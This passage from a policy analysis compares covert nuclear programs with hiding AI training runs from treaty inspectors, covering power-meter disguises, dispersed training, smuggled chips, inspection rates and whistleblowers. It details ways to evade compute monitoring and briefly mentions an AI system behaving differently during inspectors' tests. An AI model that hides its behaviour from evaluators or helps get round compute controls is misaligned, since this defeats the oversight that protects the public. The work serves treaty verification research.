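The first range has the most support because we can estimate at least rough bounds on what Israel, Iraq and Syria each spent to disguise their plants. That range excludes the cost of tunnels, since Iran and others dug them mainly for protection against bombs. Iraq's range is wide because an open Iraqi program might have used either calutrons or a reactor.

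The estimate of delay is the hardest to support with evidence. Its lower end comes from Israel's program. Its upper end assumes that secrecy explains about half of the ten-year difference Hymans found between earlier and later programs, but nobody has shown what the true share is.

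## What the nuclear cases predict about hiding AI training

Disguising a nuclear plant seldom added much to its cost, but a program could waste most of its money on inferior methods and unreliable suppliers. A government or company that wanted to break a limit on AI training would face similar choices. No international agreement limits training yet, so the evidence on AI comes from simulations, small experiments and the smuggling of restricted chips.

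### Compute and the four pairings

To train an AI model, computers process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. Analysts measure the compute used in training by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP). Like the separative work unit in enrichment, this count lets them compare work done on different machines. They measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each with the processing power of one H100, a common AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

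*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Four of them would cap the compute used in a single training run, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about five months to reach the highest of these limits, at the speed assumed in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

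Developers normally put all the chips for a training run in one place, because the chips exchange updates constantly. In low-communication training, groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, so the groups can be far apart. The table pairs this and three other ways of hiding AI training with their nuclear counterparts.

| Nuclear method | AI counterpart | What the nuclear cases predict about cost |
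|---|---|---|
| Calutrons instead of centrifuges | Training spread over many small sites | 1.3 to 13 times the open cost, judging by Iraq |
| A disguised or buried plant | A hidden data center | Up to about 1.2 times for disguise; more money and perhaps years for burial |
| Buying through brokers | Diverted chips | Modest fees, but a high risk of missing goods and of exposure |
| A secret pilot plant | A small undeclared training run | Very little, if the expensive stage can take place in the open |

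### A load as large as Tarmiya's

A large AI data center needs about as much power as a calutron plant. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Parshall's figures, which include cooling, imply about 160 megawatts. The substation at Tarmiya, Iraq's main calutron plant, could supply 175 megawatts, whereas the small centrifuge plant that Union Carbide studied in 1960 needed about 4.

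American analysts and the first inspectors saw Tarmiya and misread it, so people can see a site's electrical load without identifying its purpose. A data center of the same size would probably be harder to hide, because Tarmiya never drew its full load and hardly anyone was looking for calutrons. Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training would be looking for data centers from the start.

Outsiders might still struggle to establish what a data center contains. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved the sites openly, and that a single state-owned site would have about 70% of the capacity. But American export rules restrict sales of these chips to China, and it was unclear how the owners would get them. Outsiders can sometimes do better, as with Huawei's data center at Horinger,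 in Inner Mongolia, which the company was not hiding. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, includes a November 2026 estimate that the Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center.

Power use will also become a weaker clue. Scher and Thiergart report that the amount of computation chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, hardware equal to 100,000 H100s would need only about 12 megawatts after five years. The most advanced companies would be using far more compute by then, but a cheater could exceed a fixed limit with a much smaller building.

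### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine the size at which each method of finding data centers stops working. The table gives their findings for satellites, along with the number of known data centers that an undeclared one could be confused with.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What satellites can distinguish | Known data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
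| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little; similar equipment is common on commercial buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out a hidden facility of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Syria's false walls at Al Kibar fooled analysts who had only occasional photographs, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

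The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test of an image classifier, which recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, but four small sites are too few to show how much better.

Analysts can also count chips instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI's data covers 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million (78%) can be traced to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are attributed to China in general and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have no more than that many chips.

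That is a loose limit by nuclear standards. In South Africa, inspectors accounted for highly enriched uranium to within about one bomb's worth, whereas a million missing chips would fill ten data centers of 100,000 each. Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which covers only the most visible ones, accounts for about 15% of the chips. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI finds American sites from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment. An owner hiding a site would try to avoid leaving such evidence.

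### Disguise, burial and the sea floor

Nobody has published an estimate of the cost of disguising an AI data center as something else. The nuclear cases suggest that the building work would be cheap, perhaps under 20% of the total, but this hasn't been tested.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the sea floor. They conclude that only a well-resourced state could do it, that it would take a lot of money and time, and that concealment would be the only good reason to build it. Satellites would be most likely to spot the project during construction or maintenance. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

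The main obstacle is upkeep. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often have to fix such faults by hand, so any large hidden site would need regular access for staff, wherever it was.

A cheater could instead hide forbidden training inside a declared data center, much as Israel hid plutonium production at a declared reactor. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter outside the operator's control. Its readings revealed at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them. Of the eight disguises they tested, the most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the readings still revealed at least 87% of runs over a full day.

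In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model, a premium of about 1.9 to 3.7. This is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the premium for hiding AI training, and it is much higher than the premium for disguising a nuclear plant. The visitors to Dimona could look around but not take samples. Disguise probably requires few extra resources unless inspectors can measure the activity itself rather than just look at the site. The power readings in this study came from a model of a data center, not a real one, and the extra compute might be different at full scale.

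### Spreading training over many sites

Iraq's calutrons suggest that a cheater who has to use an inferior method will pay several times the open cost. The evidence on dispersed AI training points the same way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, the compute needed for an equally good model rises with the number of sites as follows:

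**compute needed ÷ compute needed at one site = (number of sites)^0.195**

This gives a factor of about 2.5 at 100 sites and 6 at 10,000. Epoch AI calls its figure for 10,000 sites naive because nobody has trained a model at that scale. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that at one scale, dispersing a run over ordinary internet links costs about three times as much as keeping it in one place, and that dispersal becomes less efficient as runs grow.

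The expense comes mainly from having to train across many small sites with slower connections, rather than from the distance between sites. Microsoft and Google are linking enormous data centers to train one model across several of them. But satellites can easily find sites that large, so a cheater who wants to avoid notice has to use small ones.

As of December 2025, the largest dispersed training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest ordinary ones. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, dispersed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade. It thinks the methods could work at frontier scale but that the projects will struggle to gather enough chips. These projects openly ask people to contribute spare computers, which a secret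 project could hardly do. A state could buy its own chips, so its main limits would be money and the risk of discovery.

Spreading a run over more sites makes each one harder to notice but leaves more of them to find. Suppose a cheater uses n sites, hidden among N buildings that could plausibly hold one. A random inspection misses them all with probability 1 − n/N. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors need roughly:

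**number of inspections = 3 × N ÷ n**

Ten times as many sites therefore means a tenth as many inspections. Parshall estimates the numbers for the United States, assuming inspectors have two years and can use electricity records to narrow the search. The table shows the hardest case for the inspectors.

| Size of the hidden run | Inspections a year for a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
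| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 40,000 | About 53,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 6,700 | About 9,800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 800 | About 1,200 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The estimates assume that the electricity data are trustworthy, that the sites use grid power and that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors missed half of the hidden sites they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. Trusting the data is a bigger assumption, because a government that was itself cheating could falsify the records.

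Electricity companies already look for hidden loads of this kind. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each using about as much power as the smallest AI site in the study. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%, but this took years, and some growers evidently escaped detection.

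A cheater with few chips could also train for longer, but if hardware and methods improve quickly, a run that starts later can overtake one already under way. On Parshall's figures, the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months at today's rate of progress, and about two years under an agreement that slowed progress sharply. Such an agreement would make slow, secret training more worthwhile, though longer runs would also give inspectors more time to find them.

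### Smuggled chips

The best real-world evidence on the cost of concealment comes from the smuggling of export-controlled American AI chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the country's AI compute.

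Smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two cases for which Epoch AI gives both prices, the ratios were about 1.3 and 2.1. The premium on a whole data center would be smaller, because the markup does not apply to the building or the power supply. If chips made up half the cost, paying 1.5 to 2 times as much for them would raise the total by 25% to 50%.

This is far more than the 3% commission on Libya's piping system, but the buyers seem much more likely to get what they pay for. Libya depended on one network, which never delivered the rotors for its centrifuges. Buyers in China can choose among more than 70 sellers that the Wall Street Journal found in 2024, and reporters have seen smuggled chips inside the country. So a prediction based on the nuclear cases seems to put the fees too low and the risk of paying for nothing too high.

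But smuggling chips into China is easier than hiding them from treaty inspectors would be. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers can advertise. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. It drew partly on Chinese government records. A government that had promised to limit its own AI training could not leave such purchases in public records, and its middlemen would probably charge more for the extra risk.

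Nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected, so Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its estimate of how many chips got through depends heavily on this assumption.

### Small runs and hidden reserves

Small training runs need little equipment, which was also the main advantage of secret pilot plants. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs so few chips that inspectors might have to make 40,000 visits a year to find it, and a cheater could keep it to few enough sites to lose little efficiency. The premium for hiding a small run is probably close to 1, as it was for a small centrifuge plant in a country that knew how to build one. But Iran and Brazil could build their large plants in the open, whereas a cheater who wanted to go on to a forbidden large run would have to hide that run too.

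In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly. A supplement estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly divert a total of between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the time the agreement began. The estimate assumes that both countries act competently, that the United States carries out the plan's policies, and that China starts diverting chips a year in advance. It counts only what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

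Even these small percentages would amount to many chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The largest data centers held about 300,000 at the end of 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, says the forecasters expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a project using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, since everyone else would have far more compute.

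That calculation is less certain than the share of missing chips. It depends on how well the agreement keeps new training methods from reaching the hidden project, because better methods would let the project do more with the same chips. The forecasters also designed the agreement they are assessing. But governments have sometimes acted without unambiguous evidence. Israel bombed Syria's reactor although American intelligence had only low confidence that it was for weapons, so a state that diverted chips could face consequences well before anyone proved the diversion.

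### Exposure through people and suppliers

People and documents identified more secret nuclear plants than sensors did. Hidden AI training would also involve many people who could reveal it. In Parshall's dispersed scenario, the owner of each building would have to cooperate, and technicians would have to visit about once a year. Electricians and internet providers might notice unusual equipment. A single large site would need the cooperation of fewer building owners, but it would need a permanent staff.

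Suppliers are an even better source of information. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips from the factory would remain practical even if the legal limit became very low, but finding existing chips in small buildings would not. Under an agreement, it could therefore be easier to stop a hidden stock from growing than to find the chips already missing.

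The smuggling cases support the prediction about suppliers. In the largest one, American prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, which makes servers, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. Most of the other known cases also came from indictments and from reporters who talked to dealers. Like the nuclear record, this evidence leaves out anyone who was never caught. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical surveillance cheap and false information widespread. The CIA has an interest in this forecast because it recruits human sources, but the forecast fits what has happened so far.

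Even a good chance of discovery may not be enough to deter cheating. Parshall uses a standard rule, under which it pays to cheat whenever:

**chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)**

To deter cheating, inspectors need at least a 50% chance of catching the cheater if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, and at least 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. Secret nuclear programs faced roughly a 40% to 90% chance of losing the plant before it produced anything useful, and governments still started them. A government that expected advanced AI to be as valuable as a bomb might accept similar odds.

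Studies of satellites and of electricity use strongly support the prediction that small runs are affordable to hide, since both find that detection gets much harder as sites shrink. The prediction that hiding gets more expensive near the frontier is plausible, but it rests on models and small experiments, which give premiums of roughly 2 to 6. Real cases support the prediction that people and suppliers are the weak point, but those cases involve moving chips, not training a model in secret. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be much easier to enforce than one of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. Enforcing the lower limits would need close control of chip sales and people willing to report violations.

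## Where the comparison with AI training fails

AI training differs from making weapons material in ways that could make it more or less costly to hide than the nuclear cases suggest. Several of these differences exist only while AI is improving quickly, so an agreement that slowed progress would reduce them.

| Difference from a nuclear program | Effect on the cost of hiding | If an agreement slowed AI progress |
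|---|---|---|
| The frontier moves, so delay destroys value | Higher | Much weaker |
| Hardware ages quickly | Higher | Weaker |
| A model is worth most in wide use, which can reveal it | Higher for companies, little change for governments | Unchanged |
| A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper | Lower | Weaker |
| Chips are mass-produced civilian goods | Lower for existing chips | Weaker if the agreement also controlled chip production |
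| Computing leaves no isotopic trace | Slightly lower | Unchanged |
| The same hardware has lawful uses | Lower until inspectors can measure what chips do | Unchanged |
| People can copy or steal finished models | Lower, because a thief needs no training run | Unchanged |
| No inspectorate exists | Lower | Weaker as an inspectorate gained experience |

### Falling costs and a moving frontier

A nuclear weapon needs a fixed amount of material. A program that takes ten years instead of five still produces a bomb, but an AI model that arrives five years late may be worth very little. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024 on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

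Any given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach over time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of math, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year on average. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

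At that rate, a patient cheater could soon make up for the cost of secrecy. Suppose that hiding triples the cost of training a model with a fixed capability, that training costs fall 13-fold a year, and that the hidden project benefits from every improvement. The hidden run will cost what an open run costs today once costs have fallen by a factor of three:

**waiting time = ln(premium) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost) = ln 3 ÷ ln 13 = 0.43 years**

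That is about five months. The table gives the wait in months for other premiums and rates.

| Premium | Costs fall 13-fold a year | 4.7-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 |

The 13-fold rate is the weakest assumption because it measures how fast the cost of running models falls, not the cost of training them. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new capability until competition lowers the price, which doesn't make training cheaper. They also find that the price falls about 75-fold a year when a capability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary by test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls ranging from about 3-fold on one math test to as much as 1,000-fold.

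Waiting doesn't help a developer that has to match the frontier, because its open rivals benefit from the same improvements and use the savings to train better models. If both sides spend the same amount, the hidden developer can always afford only what its rivals could afford five months earlier, and it still pays three times as much for each advance. On Epoch AI's index, five months of progress is about six points, roughly the gap between o1-mini and o1, which OpenAI released in late 2024.

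The gap widens if the rivals' budgets grow faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If rivals' training budgets grew that fast and the hidden project's stayed flat, the project would fall from a third of their useful compute to a twelfth after one year and a forty-eighth after two.

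Spreading the work over many sites would not let a secret project catch up with the largest companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but not how much they need. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement in these methods.

But a cheater may not need to match the frontier. A government might want a model for one purpose, such as cyberattacks, and care only whether it is good enough for that. And if everyone else obeyed a limit on training, the frontier would move much more slowly, so a model that arrived late could still be the best in the world. The moving frontier therefore hinders secret training most when there is no limit to evade.

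Falling costs also give people less reason to cheat to reach a fixed level of AI capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Anyone content with today's best capability could therefore wait for it, whereas a state that wanted a bomb could not expect to buy one legally a year later. Waiting would not work if an agreement prevented developers from releasing such models.

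### Hardware that loses its value

Highly enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely, so a state can hide a stock and use it decades later, but a hidden stock of chips quickly becomes less useful compared with what others have. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a hoard with 1% of the total would fall to about 0.15% after two years if its owner added nothing. Newer chips are also more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of Google AI chips shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful.

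To stay competitive, a secret AI project would have to keep buying chips, and each purchase could expose it. Libya ran a similar risk when it ordered thousands of centrifuge parts, but it would not have needed to replace them with better ones every few years.

This handicap would shrink under an agreement that restricted chip production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such restrictions as a costly way to keep violations from becoming easier. But the restrictions would also make any chips that a cheater had hidden beforehand more valuable, so a tight limit on new chips would require an accurate count of existing ones.

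### Using a secret model

A bomb can deter an enemy without being detonated. A commercial AI developer earns money from a model only if customers use it, but releasing a model far better than the rules allow would raise questions about how it was trained. If the developer kept the model to itself, it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, and that loss could be larger than the cost of any disguise.

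Governments would lose much less by hiding AI training than by hiding a nuclear weapons program. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public AI products would miss models used for disinformation, cyberattacks or secret research. A developer might also recognize the inspectors' tests and have its system behave differently during them.

Even a company might be able to profit from a forbidden model without releasing it. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research showing that a developer could train a model above a legal limit, never release it, and distill it into a marketable model below the limit. To catch this, inspectors would have to verify how the developer trained the smaller model as well as what it can do.

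### Chips as civilian goods

Few customers needed parts for thousands of centrifuges, so such an order was suspicious in itself. But AI chips are ordinary commercial products. About 800,000 of Google's chips shipped in one quarter of 2026, with the combined processing power of 2 million H100s. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 5% of that, and a buyer could give many plausible reasons for an order of that size.

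The best counterargument is that few factories make the chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that uranium and nuclear equipment come from many more places than advanced chips do. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make fairly advanced chips in 2023. Because inspectors could track new chips from these plants, mass production mainly lowers the cost of hiding chips already in circulation.

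### What inspectors could measure

Uranium particles at Kalaye Electric exposed Iran's nuclear work there even after Iran had cleared the site. Forbidden chips would leave no comparable trace in a data center once they were removed. Baker says AI has no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling, and Ansari adds that border guards cannot detect chips by their radiation.

AI training leaves no particles for inspectors to sample, but this probably wouldn't make hiding it much cheaper, since samples did not lead anyone to an unknown plant in the nuclear cases. Inspectors would have other evidence of a working data center, such as heat and power use. The lack of samples would matter most if inspectors reached a site after the owner had cleared it.

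The lawful uses of AI chips may be a more important difference. Nuclear equipment has civilian uses too, which Baker counts as a similarity between the two fields, but an inspector at a declared enrichment plant can measure the uranium and tell whether it is for reactors or weapons. The same AI chips can train a forbidden model one day and serve ordinary customers the next, and a visitor would notice no change. Baker and colleagues describe the step from finding a data center to knowing what it does as "a large leap". Nuclear inspectors have never had to solve this problem, so their experience offers little guidance.

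The same team proposes checking with chips that record their own work, separate devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. The small experiments on disguising power use suggest that, if these methods worked, hiding forbidden training inside a declared data center could become expensive. But Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and until then hiding training there could cost little.

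A cheater might also avoid training by stealing a finished model. Pakistan still had to build a plant after obtaining centrifuge designs stolen from Urenco, whereas a thief who copied a model would have the product itself.

### Starting without an inspectorate

The IAEA had decades of experience before it began looking seriously for undeclared plants. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and expanded during the 1960s to all kinds of declared facilities. No equivalent body inspects AI data centers, so cheating would probably be easiest in the first years of an agreement, while inspectors were still learning.

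Baker reports several reasons why the IAEA's standard agreements were so weak against secret plants. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find such plants, thought few countries could build a complete fuel cycle alone, and considered broad access for inspectors politically unacceptable. A new inspectorate could learn from these mistakes and seek from the start the right to visit undeclared sites.

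IAEA inspectors were seldom the first to find secret nuclear sites, so the lack of an AI inspectorate may matter less for finding sites than for dealing with them afterward. Without inspectors, the parties to an AI agreement might still catch cheaters, but they would have more trouble proving a violation to other governments.

### Governments and companies as hiders

States ran the secret nuclear programs, and they could punish people who talked and force others to work. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years, and Iraq forced an engineer to work on its calutrons. Companies can't imprison people or force them to work. Their employees can take what they know to a competitor, and some countries have laws that protect those who report wrongdoing.

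Some governments also pay for tips. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) points to a dramatic rise in tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people whose information leads to large penalties. A similar reward for reporting forbidden training could exceed years of an engineer's salary. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project.

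A company's spending could also expose it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that covert AI projects might leave a substantial trail of payments for chips and other equipment. A company would have to hide these payments from its auditors and investors, whereas a government can put them in a secret budget, as Brazil did with the money for its navy's centrifuges.

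These differences make secrecy harder for a company acting alone than the nuclear record suggests. They matter much less if the company's own government backs the project, because it could classify the work, prosecute anyone who revealed it and supply the money. Baker and colleagues also warn that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a government backed a company's violation. As one remedy, they suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity.

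The chance that a whistleblower will expose a project also depends on how many people know about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or to designing and making the chips, few enough for other governments to monitor. But a hidden project might need only a small, loyal group of them, and even fewer if AI systems took over more of the research. Secret nuclear plants needed technicians, builders and guards as well as scientists, and software cannot replace most of them.

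### For and against nuclear precedents

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, made an early case for learning from nuclear inspections. Baker starts with the obstacles nuclear negotiators faced, mainly secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents. For each, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame something at least as difficult. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so governments might also agree to disclose where their data centers are. In later inspections, soft covers over warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design.

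Baker concludes that with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved. To prepare, governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing commercial or military secrets. They would also need to set up a limited verification system early, with rules that made it easy to expand.

The nuclear track record is encouraging but thin. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest system in each of three fields, including IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol. But no state is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment or plutonium plant while under a protocol, so that system is almost untested against the cheating it was meant to catch. The older safeguards agreements failed against such cheating in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker acknowledges both points. Those failures are more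 relevant to hidden AI training than the absence of known failures under the protocol.

Ansari's 2026 review is more cautious. Ansari accepts that AI chips, like nuclear material, have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, are easy to count and come from a concentrated industry. But the nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI is changing much faster. The IAEA also works only with its members' consent, and an AI inspectorate would probably face the same limit.

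Ansari's main worry is timing. The review rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that most of those best suited to a treaty are among the least developed. Building and deploying them would take roughly six to eight years or more. Ansari estimates that chipmaking could become too widespread for governments to impose these measures by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. Both dates are judgments based on other people's research, but either would leave little time to spare. The review also borrows a modest standard from the IAEA, requiring that tampering with chips leave evidence inspectors can find, but not that it be impossible.

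Other precedents may fit parts of the problem better. Ansari notes that criminals split bank transfers to stay below reporting thresholds, much as a developer might split a training run among cloud providers. To counter this, banks must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Similar rules for cloud providers would not help with a developer that owned its chips, because no provider would be involved to report it.

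People who draw on nuclear precedents also disagree about what an AI agreement should achieve. Baker and colleagues think it is probably unrealistic to stop everyone from reaching a given capability forever, because chips and methods keep improving. They would use inspections to track the most advanced AI, so that governments could prepare defenses against new capabilities before these spread. On this view, if secrecy delayed a cheater by a year, everyone else would have that year to prepare.

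*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty whose restrictions could last for decades. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every mental task) too dangerous to build at present. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and prohibit keeping chips equivalent to more than about 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. It would also restrict research into better training methods, so that falling training costs don't undermine these limits.

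A ban on research would directly address the falling cost of capabilities, but it would be harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher and colleagues judge covert AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because it needs relatively few chips and has no other easily visible features. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and would check permitted training runs for unapproved methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. A secret laboratory could avoid that check by never using its discoveries in a declared run, but it would then also need hidden chips to benefit from them.
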